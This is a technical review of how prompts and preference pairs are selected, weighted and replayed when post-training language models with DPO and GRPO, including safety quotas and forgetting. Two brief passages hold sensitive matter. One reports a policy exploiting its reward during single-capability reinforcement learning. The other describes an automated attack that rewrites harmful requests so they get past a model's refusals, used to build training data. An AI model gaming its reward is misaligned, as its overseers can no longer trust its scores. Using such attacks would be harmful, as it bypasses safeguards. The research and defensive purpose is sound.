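Their selection method treats small clusters better than their measure does. To keep 1% of the examples, it forms one cluster for each example it will keep, then draws one example at random from each cluster. A cluster of ten examples therefore always contributes one, while a random 1% sample would miss the cluster about 90% of the time. This protects a rare stratum only if its examples form their own clusters.

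On the three question sets, this method did about as well as random selection. Pandia and colleagues then tried 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a much more varied collection, with OLMo 2 7B. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning problems, and HumanEval tests whether a model can write working code:

| Selection | BBH: 1% kept | 25% kept | HumanEval: 1% kept | 25% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest perplexity | 11.5% | 48.3% | 6.5% | 31.4% |
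| Most variable confidence | 7.5% | 47.9% | 14.9% | 30.6% |
| Lowest confidence | 45.2% | 48.0% | 15.7% | 29.5% |
| Most variable gradients | 45.7% | 48.3% | 30.5% | 32.3% |
| Random | 47.4% | 48.2% | 30.8% | 37.5% |
| Coverage | 48.6% | 48.4% | 30.5% | 40.2% |

Training on the full dataset gave 48.5% on BBH and 45.9% on HumanEval. Selecting 1% of the data, or 500 examples, by either of two difficulty scores reduced BBH performance almost to zero, probably because the model stopped giving answers in the expected form. With 5% of the data, BBH performance recovered for both scores. On HumanEval, every difficulty score still trailed random selection by at least five points, even with a quarter of the data.

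Selecting for coverage beat random selection in 11 of 15 comparisons across these two tests and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and tied in one. Most of the differences were small. Choosing the example with the highest perplexity within each cluster, instead of a random one, did not improve results and made them worse when little data was kept.

### Why the results disagree

The studies select from different pools of responses. Melikidze and colleagues choose from the responses of thirty models, so they can find pairs with a large gap in quality. Oh and colleagues have less to choose from because one small model writes all the responses in their experiments. The difference in pools may also explain why Melikidze and colleagues favour large gaps while Qi and colleagues favour small ones. Qi and colleagues' version of UltraFeedback already pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to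 each prompt, so a small implicit gap there can indicate a clear difference in quality that the selecting model has not learned.

Whether informative selection beats random sampling also depends on the judge's reliability. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge contradicts the true ranking 38% of the time when the reward gap between two responses is 0.5, but only 5% of the time when it is 3. Uncertain pairs often have small gaps, so choosing them makes sense if the labels are reliable enough to resolve the uncertainty, but with noisy labels it raises the share of wrong labels in the training data.

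A weaker model may have more to gain from selection. *CoAct* began with a model that solved only 23.5% of GSM8K and trained it on reliably labelled reasoning problems. After four rounds of DPO, accuracy was 34.6% with random selection and 39.4% with a combination of entropy and preference certainty. On the harder MATH problems, the combination was no better than random selection after the first round. Oh and colleagues suspect that modern models need only light steering, which random prompts already provide. But a stronger model can also suffer less from a poor selection rule, as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did with hard prompts.

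Budget affects prompt selection and response selection differently. When Pandia and colleagues kept only 1% of the data, some difficulty scores failed badly, and Qi and colleagues' safety results collapsed at 5%. Vysogorets and colleagues found that score-based pruning harmed weak classes most when it kept the fewest images. Melikidze and colleagues, by contrast, got most of their benefit for policies from the first 5,000 to 10,000 pairs. A developer who can collect only a few labels therefore has better evidence for drawing prompts broadly and selecting among the responses than for selecting the prompts.

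Most of these tests would also miss harm to easy, rare or safety-critical requests. If selection improved results by 2 points on 95% of requests and worsened them by 20 points on the remaining 5%, the average would still rise by 0.9 points. The studies report general quality, mathematics, coding or knowledge, apart from the safety category in RewardBench and the harmlessness runs of Oh and colleagues. None gives separate results for rare languages, over-refusal or abstention.

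## How should quotas and a random share be set?

Developers can keep selecting prompts by informativeness and limit what it neglects by drawing part of the training set at random from the pool, or by setting a quota that reserves places for particular strata. A random share needs no list of strata and gives some guarantee about average performance. A quota protects a small stratum much better, but only if the reserved prompts still change the model, which they often don't under GRPO.

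### What a random share guarantees

Let $p(x)$ be how often prompt $x$ occurs in deployment, when people use the released model, and $s(x)$ how often the selector picks it. If developers draw a fraction $a$ of the training prompts at random, training prompts follow

$$q(x) = (1-a)\,s(x) + a\,p(x).$$

The first term can't be negative, so $q(x) \ge a\,p(x)$ and the ratio $p(x)/q(x)$ is at most $1/a$. For any loss $L$ that is never negative,

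$$\mathbb{E}_p[L] = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,L(x)\right] \le \frac{1}{a}\,\mathbb{E}_q[L].$$

With a random share of 20%, the average loss in deployment is at most five times the average loss on prompts drawn the same way as the training set. If the policy fails on 1% of such prompts, it fails on at most 5% of deployment prompts, whichever prompts the selector picks. Without a random share there is no such limit, because the selector may never pick a prompt that people send every day.

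The loss must measure behaviour, such as the rate of bad responses, so the GRPO loss is unsuitable. Developers must also measure the loss on new prompts, because the model may have memorised the old ones. The pool must also resemble deployment. If a language is twice as common in deployment as in the pool, the ratio for its prompts can reach $2/a$.

In the pool of 100,000 prompts described earlier, with offline selection and eight new responses per prompt, about 88% of the selected prompts would give mixed outcomes, against 40% of randomly drawn ones. A random share of 20% would lower the overall figure to 78%, and each further 10 percentage points of random share would lower it by about 5 more. The bound improves quickly at first and then slowly, from 20 at a random share of 5% to 5 at 20% and 2 at 50%.

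The guarantee covers only the average loss. If a stratum makes up a fraction $w$ of deployment, its loss can be as high as $\mathbb{E}_q[L]/(aw)$. For harmful requests at 2% of deployment and a random share of 20%, this bound is 250 times the training loss. Harmful requests would make up only 0.4% of the training distribution, so the policy could comply with every one of them and still have an overall failure rate below 1%.

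A random share also adds few harmful or rare prompts. With a 20% random share, a training set of 5,000 prompts contains about 22 harmful requests, 20 from the random part and two from the selected part. A random part of 1,000 prompts includes none of the 20 Maltese prompts in the earlier example 82% of the time.

### Importance weighting

Developers can also correct for selection by multiplying the loss on each prompt by $w(x) = p(x)/q(x)$. The expected weighted loss in training is then exactly the deployment loss:

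$$\mathbb{E}_q[w(x)L(x)] = \mathbb{E}_p[L(x)].$$

In the example with a 20% random share, the weights are 2.8 for each everyday request, 0.46 for each hard problem, 2.0 for each prompt in the low-success language and 4.6 for each harmful request.

Large weights make the result noisy because a few prompts then determine much of it. By a common rule of thumb, $n$ weighted examples are worth about $n/\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]$ unweighted ones. Here $\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]$ is about 2, so the 5,000 prompts are worth roughly 2,500 random ones. Because $\mathbb{E}_q[w^2] = \mathbb{E}_p[w] \le 1/a$, a random share of 20% guarantees that they are worth at least 1,000. Without a random share, they would be worth about 1,200, and the two harmful requests expected among them would each have a weight of about 50.

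Importance weighting also reverses much of the intended effect of selection, since everyday requests again account for 60% of the loss. This makes sense if developers select prompts to save labels but still want to optimise the deployment average. It is less suitable for harmful requests, because they are rare in deployment but mistakes on them are serious. It also has no effect on a prompt with no gradient, since multiplying zero by any weight gives zero.

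### Quotas and floors

Quotas take more work to set up:

1. Developers divide the pool into strata whose failures they would want to know about separately, such as languages or kinds of harmful request.
2. They estimate how common each stratum is in deployment by labelling a random sample of real requests. With 1,000 requests, the margin of error for a stratum at 2% is about 0.9 points. A stratum that makes up one request in 5,000 is missing from such a sample 82% of the time, so developers have to add strata of this size from their own knowledge.
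3. They set a floor for each stratum, a number of training prompts below which it may not fall.
4. They fill each floor with the most informative prompts in that stratum, and spend the rest of the budget on the most informative prompts overall.

Survey statistics has a standard rule for dividing a sample between strata. Let stratum $h$ have $N_h$ members and a standard deviation of $\sigma_h$ in the quantity of interest, and let $W_h$ be its share of the population. If developers sample $n_h$ members from each stratum, the variance of the estimated overall average is

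$$\sum_h \frac{W_h^2\sigma_h^2}{n_h}.$$

Minimising this for a fixed total $n$ makes each $n_h$ proportional to $W_h\sigma_h$. This is Neyman allocation:

$$n_h = n\,\frac{N_h\sigma_h}{\sum_k N_k\sigma_k}.$$

For a pass/fail outcome with success rate $p$, $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the square root of the reward variance that selectors already use. The table shows the rule's allocation for the example beside one with floors of 1,000 everyday requests, 300 prompts in the low-success language and 300 harmful requests. The remaining 3,400 places go to prompts that pass the mixed-outcome filter.

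| Stratum | Selection only | 20% random share | Neyman allocation | Floors, then selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 582 | 1,066 | 1,246 | 1,396 |
| Hard problems | 4,360 | 3,838 | 3,653 | 2,965 |
| Low-success language | 56 | 75 | 88 | 338 |
| Harmful requests | 2 | 22 | 13 | 301 |

Neyman allocation gives harmful requests only 13 places, because it is meant to estimate an average precisely and harmful requests barely affect the average. It may even give them none. For example, developers might estimate the standard deviation from eight responses to each of 50 harmful prompts. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, there is a 67% chance that all 400 responses are refusals. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and harmful requests would get no places.

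Including the severity of failure in the formula doesn't solve this. If complying with a harmful request counts as 100 times worse than other failures, the allocation rises to 1,046 places when developers know the true spread, but stays at zero when they have measured a spread of zero. DRoP's quotas have the same weakness because they follow measured error rates. Developers therefore have to set the floor by how severe a failure would be, whatever the measured spread.

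One way to choose it is to decide what failure rate $f$ would be intolerable and reserve enough prompts that training would probably produce at least one failure at that rate. With $G$ responses per prompt, a 95% chance requires about

$$m \approx \frac{3}{Gf}$$

prompts. For a rate of 0.1% and eight responses that is 375. A floor of 300 gives a 91% chance, while the 22 harmful prompts from the random share give 16%. The formula sets a minimum for encountering failures, which may be too few to change the model. When Shi and colleagues added unanswerable problems to their training data, a 1% share did little and a 10% share restored most of the missing abstention.

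Each floor leaves fewer places for the other floors and for all other prompts. In the example, floors take almost a third of the places that hard problems would have had. If developers cross 20 languages with 10 kinds of harm, a floor of only 25 prompts for each combination uses up the whole budget of 5,000. Separate floors for each language and each kind of harm need fewer places, but some combinations may be missing. A floor can also exceed the number of prompts available. Filling 300 places from 20 Maltese prompts means using each one 15 times, so the developers would do better to collect more.

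### Why a quota can fail under GRPO

In the example, one pass of the filter finds about 16 harmful prompts with mixed outcomes. The developers have to fill the other 284 places with prompts that the policy refused all eight times. Groups of responses with identical outcomes add no reward gradient, as *ExTra* (2026) also proves. Most of the 16 mixed prompts had mixed outcomes only by chance. If the policy writes new responses in training, the 300 reserved prompts together produce about 2.4 mixed groups per pass.

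The same thing distorts the balance between larger strata. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Multi-Task GRPO* while training Qwen2.5-3B on three kinds of puzzle with verifiable rewards: Countdown (using arithmetic to reach a target number), Zebra (logic puzzles) and ARC (inferring a rule from examples). An algorithm that gave more weight to whichever task was doing badly assigned ARC an average weight of about 0.80. But filtering removed prompts whose responses all had the same reward, and so many of these were ARC prompts that ARC made up only about 0.45 of the prompts left.

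Their remedy, a ratio-preserving sampler, applies the quota after filtering. It first sets a target number of useful prompts for each task. It then samples extra prompts from each task in proportion to

$$z_k \min\!\left(\frac{1}{1-\rho_k},\,5\right),$$

where $z_k$ is the task's intended share and $\rho_k$ the fraction of its recent prompts that gave no gradient. Suppose two tasks should each supply half the batch, and 80% of prompts in one and 20% in the other have no gradient. The sampler draws 80% of its prompts from the task with more wasted prompts, and equal numbers from the two tasks survive. If a task still falls short, the sampler tries again, for up to ten rounds in this experiment.

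| Training method | Accuracy on worst task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, equal sampling | 30.3% | 52.0% |
| GRPO, more weight for weak tasks | 41.9% | 43.9% |
| *DAPO*, equal sampling | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Equal shares enforced after filtering | 54.6% | 68.9% |

Combining the enforced shares with extra weight for weak tasks raised accuracy on the worst task to 58.8%. The mismatch between intended and actual shares is well established, but the benefit of correcting it is less certain. With 200 test problems per task, each task's accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the two-point gain over *DAPO* on the worst task could be due to chance. The larger differences in the table come with filtering and refilling the batch, which *DAPO* also does.

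The combined method was about 10% slower per step than *DAPO*, but after 80 hours of training it reached 53.6% on its worst task, against 43.2% for *DAPO*. Ramesh and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a mixture of mathematics, science questions and ARC, where the method reached 37.6% on the worst task, against 25.0% for *DAPO*. In a test with easy, medium and hard versions of each puzzle, milder settings of the method improved results on the hard versions but made results on the easy ones worse than under *DAPO*, so protecting the weakest tasks doesn't necessarily protect skills the model already has.

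The sampler works when a moderate share of prompts is wasted. In the example, more than 99% of the harmful requests are wasted, and the formula would give an oversampling factor of 125, above the cap of five. Producing 300 mixed groups would take about 37,600 tests, or 19 passes through all 2,000 harmful prompts.

### Making reserved prompts count

Sampling more responses per prompt makes each prompt more likely to give a mixed group, but when failures are rare, it hardly changes the number of mixed groups per response. A harmful prompt with a failure rate of 0.1% gives a mixed group 0.8% of the time with eight responses and 6.2% of the time with 64. Testing 2,000 prompts eight times each therefore finds about as many failures as testing 250 prompts 64 times each. Larger groups help mainly when the developers have run out of prompts, and they don't always help enough. Ramesh and colleagues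 used 72 responses per prompt in the three-puzzle experiment, and ARC still fell far short of its intended share. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) also proves that a small spread in rewards caps the gradient, which limits the effect of a lone failure in a large group.

Choosing somewhat harder prompts within the stratum is more efficient. A prompt that the policy handles correctly 90% of the time gives a mixed group 57% of the time, so 300 of them would produce about 171 mixed groups instead of 2.4. For harmful requests, developers can write such prompts deliberately. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA used an automated attack to rewrite harmful requests, tested them on an early version of the model, and trained on those that often got past its refusals. But the model is then trained on disguised requests rather than ordinary ones, and an attack that worked on the early version may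 not work on a later one.

Developers can also add a response to the group themselves. If the policy refuses seven times and the developers add one harmful answer as the eighth response, each refusal gets an advantage of +0.38 and the harmful answer gets −2.65. *EP-GRPO* describes a related method, RE-GRPO, that keeps a store of difficult bad examples. But the policy would probably never have written the added answer, so making it even less likely may do little to prevent the failures the policy is prone to. Adding responses makes more sense on prompts where the policy always fails. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) trains on a stronger teacher model's correct solutions to those prompts with a supervised loss, which amounts to giving every token an advantage of +1. This method would suit the low-success language.

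Another option is to reward something besides the pass or fail. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) combines an accuracy reward with a diversity reward, in proportions $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. If all the answers are equally accurate, the variance that remains is

$$(1-\delta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(R_{\text{div}}).$$

A reward for explaining refusals clearly would work the same way. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. When all responses to a prompt are equally accurate, this division cancels the minor reward's weight, $1-\delta$, so the minor reward determines the whole update, however small that weight is. Variants that skip the division keep the minor reward's influence small.

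A penalty for departing from a reference model acts directly on solved prompts. Suppose the reference model refuses 99.9% of the time. The KL divergence is zero if the policy refuses equally often, 0.014 if it refuses 99% of the time and 0.15 at 95%, so the penalty grows as the policy refuses less often. It works only if the reference model already behaves well, so it can preserve refusals but can't teach the low-success language. It also restrains useful change if developers apply it to every prompt. They could apply it only to reserved prompts, although none of the recipes discussed below describes doing so. Ramesh and colleagues set the penalty to zero, so their training doesn't have this protection.

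DPO avoids much of the problem because every labelled pair has some gradient. If the policy ranks 300 refusal pairs correctly by a margin of 4, each has a weight of about 0.018, and together they count as much as 11 pairs with a margin of zero. If training on other prompts shrinks the margin to 1, each pair's weight rises to 0.27 and their combined influence grows 15-fold, even if nobody notices the change. The pairs have to contrast a refusal with a harmful answer, since Razin and colleagues found that pairs of two refusals can weaken refusal. The margin is also an imperfect warning sign, because it can stay wide while both responses become less likely.

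### Early mixtures: Llama 2 and HelpSteer2

For Llama 2, released in 2023, Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. It trained the helpfulness model on all of its helpfulness comparisons, combined with equal parts of data from its safety comparisons and from public datasets. The safety model's data was 90% safety and 10% helpfulness. Meta chose these proportions after extensive experiments, but didn't publish results for the ones it rejected. It found that the 10% of helpfulness data was especially useful for comparing two safe responses, and both responses were safe in 47% of its safety comparisons. Safety labels give little information about which of two safe responses is better, which is presumably why adding some helpfulness data helped.

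For *HelpSteer2*, a small preference dataset of 10,681 prompts for reward models, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) grouped user requests into about 1,000 topics and sampled equally from each. A request on a topic with 10 prompts was therefore 100 times as likely to be chosen as one on a topic with 1,000. They also had a language model rate each prompt's complexity from 1 to 5, and gave the highest level twice the weight of each other level. The most complex prompts therefore get a third of the places and each other level gets a sixth, which guarantees simple requests a share. Wang and colleagues justify the double weight by the need to handle complex requests in practice, not by a comparison of ratios.

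HelpSteer2 excluded all non-English prompts and all prompts containing code, because its annotators were hired for English and lacked programming expertise. A quota can't protect a stratum that developers have already removed from the pool. However, HelpSteer2's best reward model scored 91.5% on the safety part of RewardBench, although the project hadn't focused on safety. A reward model can apparently do well on a stratum without a quota if it learns what it needs from other data.

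### Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open models, gives exact prompt counts. The Think models reason at length before answering, while the Instruct models answer directly. Both use many prompts, including their safety prompts, from Tülu 3, the institute's earlier open training recipe.

| Stage | Total prompts | Safety | Multilingual | Largest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
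| Think, DPO | 200,000 | 5.9% | 2.0% | Chat and exact instructions, 33% |
| Instruct, DPO | 259,922 | 10.3% | 2.5% | Chat and exact instructions, 28% |
| Think, reinforcement learning | 104,869 | None listed | None listed | Mathematics and exact instructions, 29% each |
| Instruct, reinforcement learning | 171,950 | None listed | None listed | Mathematics, 37% |

The institute tested the DPO mixture for Instruct more thoroughly than most. It started from 100,000 nearly uniformly sampled prompts, which it calls a strong baseline, and tried removing each category or giving it half the places. It then compared nine hand-made mixtures with the baseline, and its final mixture beat random sampling. The effects were hard to predict. For example, giving more places to coding prompts made the model worse at coding. For Think, the institute reused the three best distributions from these experiments.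 The experiments don't isolate the effect of the safety share, so although 6% and 10% worked as part of a mixture, other shares might have worked as well.

There is less evidence for the reinforcement learning proportions because full comparisons were too expensive. The institute trained on single datasets for 500 to 1,000 steps, occasionally tested a mixture, and then gave each domain a roughly equal share, with slightly more for mathematics and exact instructions. Mixing did matter, since training only on exact instructions lowered the quality of general chat, while the mixture preserved both chat quality and instruction following.

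These shares also describe the prompts used in training, which may differ from the prompts that changed the model. Olmo 3's training discards groups of responses with identical rewards, refills the batch, and uses no KL penalty, so domains with many such groups may have contributed less than their share. For the 7-billion-parameter Think model, the institute had already removed prompts that the starting model solved more than 62.5% of the time. It skipped this filter for Instruct, whose purpose was general instruction following rather than complex reasoning.

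Safety scores did not consistently fall when reinforcement learning had no safety category. For the 7-billion-parameter models, the combined safety score rose from 67.7 to 70.7 for Think and fell from 89.9 to 87.6 for Instruct. However, the chat prompts came partly from real conversations and may have included some harmful requests, and a combined score doesn't show whether harmful compliance or over-refusal changed.

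### Nemotron 3

NVIDIA's recipe in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) comes closest to setting quotas and selecting prompts within them. Every batch mixes domains in a fixed ratio. Within each domain, NVIDIA picks prompts whose pass rates cluster around a target, and lowers the target during training so that the prompts become harder. When progress levels off, it measures the pass rates again with the improved model and builds a new sequence of prompts. Fixed ratios matter here because the domains range in size from 690 office tasks to 135,000 multiple-choice questions.

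NVIDIA compared this sequence with random sampling at the same domain ratios. Random sampling favoured easier tasks and kept the model from learning harder ones well. The experiment supports choosing by difficulty within a domain, but it didn't test the ratios, which NVIDIA doesn't give. The recipe also removes every prompt that the starting model always solves, so no quota includes the easiest requests. NVIDIA later released a set of training prompts for this stage. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the set as 93,244 instances in seven subsets, none of which is for safety.

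*Nemotron 3 Super* expanded the recipe to 21 training environments, each with its own tasks and rewards. Two are for safety: one reduces over-refusal and the other teaches the model to resist disguised harmful requests. NVIDIA found that training on all the environments together gave stable gains, while training on a single one severely reduced performance elsewhere. This is good evidence for including many domains, but again not for any particular ratio.

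NVIDIA used a very small quota to train the same model in a mode that answers with little reasoning. It set 2% of the reinforcement learning prompts to this mode, and later 1%, and rewarded both correctness and brevity on them. It reports that the mode improved on a wide range of benchmarks. Correct answers of different lengths earn different rewards, so these prompts could keep producing a gradient after the model had learned to solve them. The small quota also built on an existing skill, because 2% of the supervised data had already been examples of this mode.

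Reports on later models describe the same approach but don't give the proportions. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists safety and chat among its environments and uses the same method for difficulty. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) combines automatic checks and a reward model in one training stage.

### Choosing a safety share by general benchmarks

Choosing the mixture with the best benchmark average can undervalue safety data if the benchmarks don't measure safety. *Olmo 3* gives an example from the preparation of the supervised data for Instruct. The institute added up to 100,000 examples from one category at a time to a base mixture and measured the average over eight benchmarks, which covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, instruction following and chat. Safety data gave the lowest average of all the categories, 27.0 against 29.0 for the base mixture alone, while multilingual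 data made almost no difference, at 29.1. Because none of the benchmarks measured safety, the comparison could show the drop in the average but not any improvement in safety. The institute still kept a safety share of about 5% in the final supervised data. Developers who choose a mixture by its average on such benchmarks need to set the safety floor first, and then compare only mixtures that meet it.

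## Does the model forget earlier training, and does replay prevent it?

Meta trained the chat version of Llama 2 in successive rounds, from RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Until the fourth round, it used only rejection sampling, in which a model generated several answers to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and Meta fine-tuned on the best one. At first, the answers came only from the previous round's model. RLHF-V3, trained this way on RLHF-V2's answers, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming verse.

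In later rounds, Meta added the top answers from all earlier rounds to its training data. It reports that this considerably improved performance and solved the forgetting problem, but it published no figures, and it had noticed the forgetting by reading outputs. Meta's reward models also improved between rounds, which may explain some of the improvement.

The cause here was a narrow source of responses, not an informativeness filter, which removes prompts. The case is still relevant because both can make good examples of a learned skill scarce in the data while training on everything else continues. Suppose that the reward model scores lively wording above rhyme, and that each round of selection halves the odds that a poem rhymes. If 80% of poems rhyme at first (odds of 4 to 1), only 33% do after three rounds (odds of 1 to 2). Replay, which mixes earlier data into the current round, can reverse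 this. But if the same reward model selects the old answers, it may exclude the rhyming ones again.

### Training on the model's own responses

How much a model forgets depends heavily on where its training responses come from. On-policy training uses responses the model has just generated, while offline training uses a fixed set, often written by people or generated by another model.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the two methods at equal success on the new task. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, coding, instruction following and other skills. As the new skill improved, scores on these benchmarks barely changed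 with GRPO but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply after training on mathematics.

The best predictor of forgetting was how far the policy $\pi$ had moved from the starting model $\pi_0$ on prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\big].$$

Developers can measure this quantity without old data. A quadratic function of it explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a toy experiment, in which a small network learned to tell odd digits from even ones and partly forgot how to recognise clothing.

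The toy task shows why on-policy training moves the policy less. Any even digit counts as a correct answer to a picture of an even digit. Suppose the network answers "4" with probability 0.6, "8" with probability 0.2 and some odd digit otherwise. Reinforcement learning keeps the correct answers and rescales them, to 0.75 and 0.25. A supervised dataset might label every such picture "8", which is equally correct but much further from what the network already does. In general, the smallest KL divergence that makes a policy always correct on a prompt with success rate $p$ is

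$$\min_q D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_0) = -\ln p.$$

Rescaling reaches this minimum, 0.22 in the example, while the uniform label "8" requires 1.61. (This divergence runs in the opposite direction from the predictor above, but in the toy experiment it predicted forgetting almost as well.)

Shenfeld and colleagues also built a supervised dataset with the labels closest to the starting network's answers. Training on it caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the benefit comes from the responses, not the algorithm. On the science questions, fine-tuning on fresh correct answers from the policy behaved like GRPO. SimPO, a relative of DPO, caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning when trained on a fixed set of correct and incorrect answers.

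Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same contrast in larger models. They trained on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown number puzzles. The supervised responses came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average loss on other tasks, including mathematics and two safety tests, in percentage points:

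| Model and method | Instructions: gain | Loss elsewhere | Knowledge: gain | Loss elsewhere | Countdown: gain | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 25.2 | 27.8 | 11.1 | 38.5 | 25.5 | 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | 18.4 | 3.4 | 14.6 | −0.2 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised | 24.2 | 5.6 | 9.4 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 17.0 | 0.2 | 8.4 | 0.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

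Supervised training on Countdown also made Llama worse at general chat. Its win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to zero, probably because the model had begun to answer everything as if it were a number puzzle. After GRPO, the win rate was 42.0%.

Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to forgetting, except for the Llama models trained on instruction following. The age of the responses mattered more. Supervised training caused severe forgetting when it used correct answers the model had written before training, but little or none when the current model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. Stored responses therefore provide little of the protection that fresh ones do, even if an earlier version of the same model wrote them.

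Chen and colleagues are less confident that KL divergence explains forgetting. Across their models and methods, its correlation with the loss on other tasks was 0.52. Of the two supervised methods, the one with the larger divergence sometimes caused less forgetting. In a simulation with bell curves, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new behaviour was far from anything the policy already did.

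### What this implies for narrow prompt selection

These results are reassuring for developers who select prompts for online reinforcement learning, because a model trained with GRPO on number puzzles alone kept nearly all of its other measured skills. Developers who run DPO or supervised fine-tuning on a narrow selection of stored responses have more reason to worry about forgetting.

But selection may increase how far the policy has to move. By the formula above, making the policy always correct requires a KL divergence of 0.01 on a prompt it already gets right 99% of the time, but 0.69 on one it gets right 50% of the time. In the pool of 100,000 prompts described earlier, the average is 0.37 for 5,000 prompts drawn at random and 0.65 for 5,000 that pass the mixed-outcome filter. The real distances will differ, because training rarely makes a policy perfect and training on one prompt also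 changes the policy's behavior on others. Still, if Shenfeld and colleagues' rule also holds when developers change the prompts, selecting harder ones should cause more forgetting.

Both papers varied the training method and kept the prompts the same, so neither compared informative prompts with random ones. Their averages could also hide a serious loss on a small group of requests.

### Regressions after narrow training stages

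SK Telecom reports that during the development of A.X K2, reinforcement learning on a single capability often led the policy to exploit that capability's reward and get worse at behaviours the stage didn't include. The company therefore trained instruction following, human preferences and tool use together in every stage, and added safety in later ones. Between stages, it identified the model's weakest behaviours and added more data for them. It gives no figures for the regressions. Its final recipe has no KL penalty, and if the single-capability runs had none either, that may have made the regressions worse.

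Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACLArena*, measured such losses stage by stage. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, then on answering questions with a search tool, then on customer service for online shops, and finally on instruction following. The table shows percentage scores on one test of each skill:

| Stage just completed | Mathematics (AIME26) | Search (NQ) | Shop tasks | Instructions (IFEval) |
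|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| Mathematics | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| Search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| Shop tasks | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| Instructions | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |

The shop stage erased nearly all the model's gains in mathematics and search. That stage began with supervised fine-tuning, to teach the model to call the shop's tools, and then used reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues found that supervised training generally changed the parameters 3 to 7 times as much as reinforcement learning, so the supervised fine-tuning may have caused most of the loss. But the search stage also began with supervised fine-tuning, and it hardly affected mathematics.

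The final stage raised the search score from 14.6 to 33.5 without any search training, so the model still had some of the lost skill. Perhaps habits it learned from the shop tasks had interfered with searching.

Reinforcement learning alone can also weaken a model's performance on other tasks. Wang and colleagues used it to train a separate copy of the base model only on instruction following, with no supervised stage. The model's score on AIME26 fell from 6.5% to zero, though its score on a broad knowledge test rose from 65% to 80%. In the full sequence, the same kind of training raised the AIME26 score, so the effect of a stage focused on one skill evidently depends on the model it starts from.

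For preference labels, the most direct evidence comes from Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one objective and then on another, without replay. They counted how often the trained model favoured the preferred response more strongly than the original model did, so 50% means no overall change:

| First objective, then second | Dataset | First objective after stage 1 | After stage 2 |
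|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | HH-RLHF | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | HH-RLHF | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| Verbosity, then coherence | HelpSteer2 | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| Coherence, then verbosity | HelpSteer2 | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | PKU-SafeRLHF | 95.6% | 95.9% |

On HH-RLHF, harmlessness training removed two thirds of the earlier gain in helpfulness, while helpfulness training removed one third of the earlier gain in harmlessness. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the harmlessness labels gave a much stronger signal, the model lost none of its earlier gains. The test compares the probabilities of fixed responses, so it doesn't measure how often the model would refuse a harmful request.

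The gradients of the two objectives were nearly at right angles, which Bhandari and colleagues take as evidence that the objectives didn't directly oppose each other. But by the interference formula, even a slightly negative dot product raises the old loss a little at each step, and these increases can add up over a whole stage. The researchers also measured gradients only for the small set of added parameters that they trained.

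### Replaying old preference pairs

The simplest kind of replay adds labelled pairs from earlier rounds to the current DPO data, which requires no new responses or labels. How well it works depends on the reference model, which developers often reset to the current policy at the start of each round, as Bhandari and colleagues did. The implicit reward measures how much the policy has changed since the last reset, so right after a reset every old pair has a margin of zero and a weight of one half, however well the policy already ranks it. Satisfied pairs keep the low weight described earlier only if developers use the old reference model for them.

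With repeated resets, each round pushes the two responses further apart. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the implicit margin by 2, the ratio between their probabilities grows by a factor of $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. Another round of replay can increase the ratio by the same factor. *COPR* (2024), a method for learning new preferences without losing old ones, warns that DPO can overfit replayed pairs in this way and get worse at the earlier task.

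*COPR* gives each response a fixed target probability instead. For the responses $y$ that people have ranked for a prompt, the target is

$$P^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy before that task and $r$ depends only on the response's rank. With two responses, the rewards are +0.5 and −0.5. If the responses were equally likely before and $\beta = 1$, the better one gets a target of 73%. Once the policy reaches it, the pair stops pushing.

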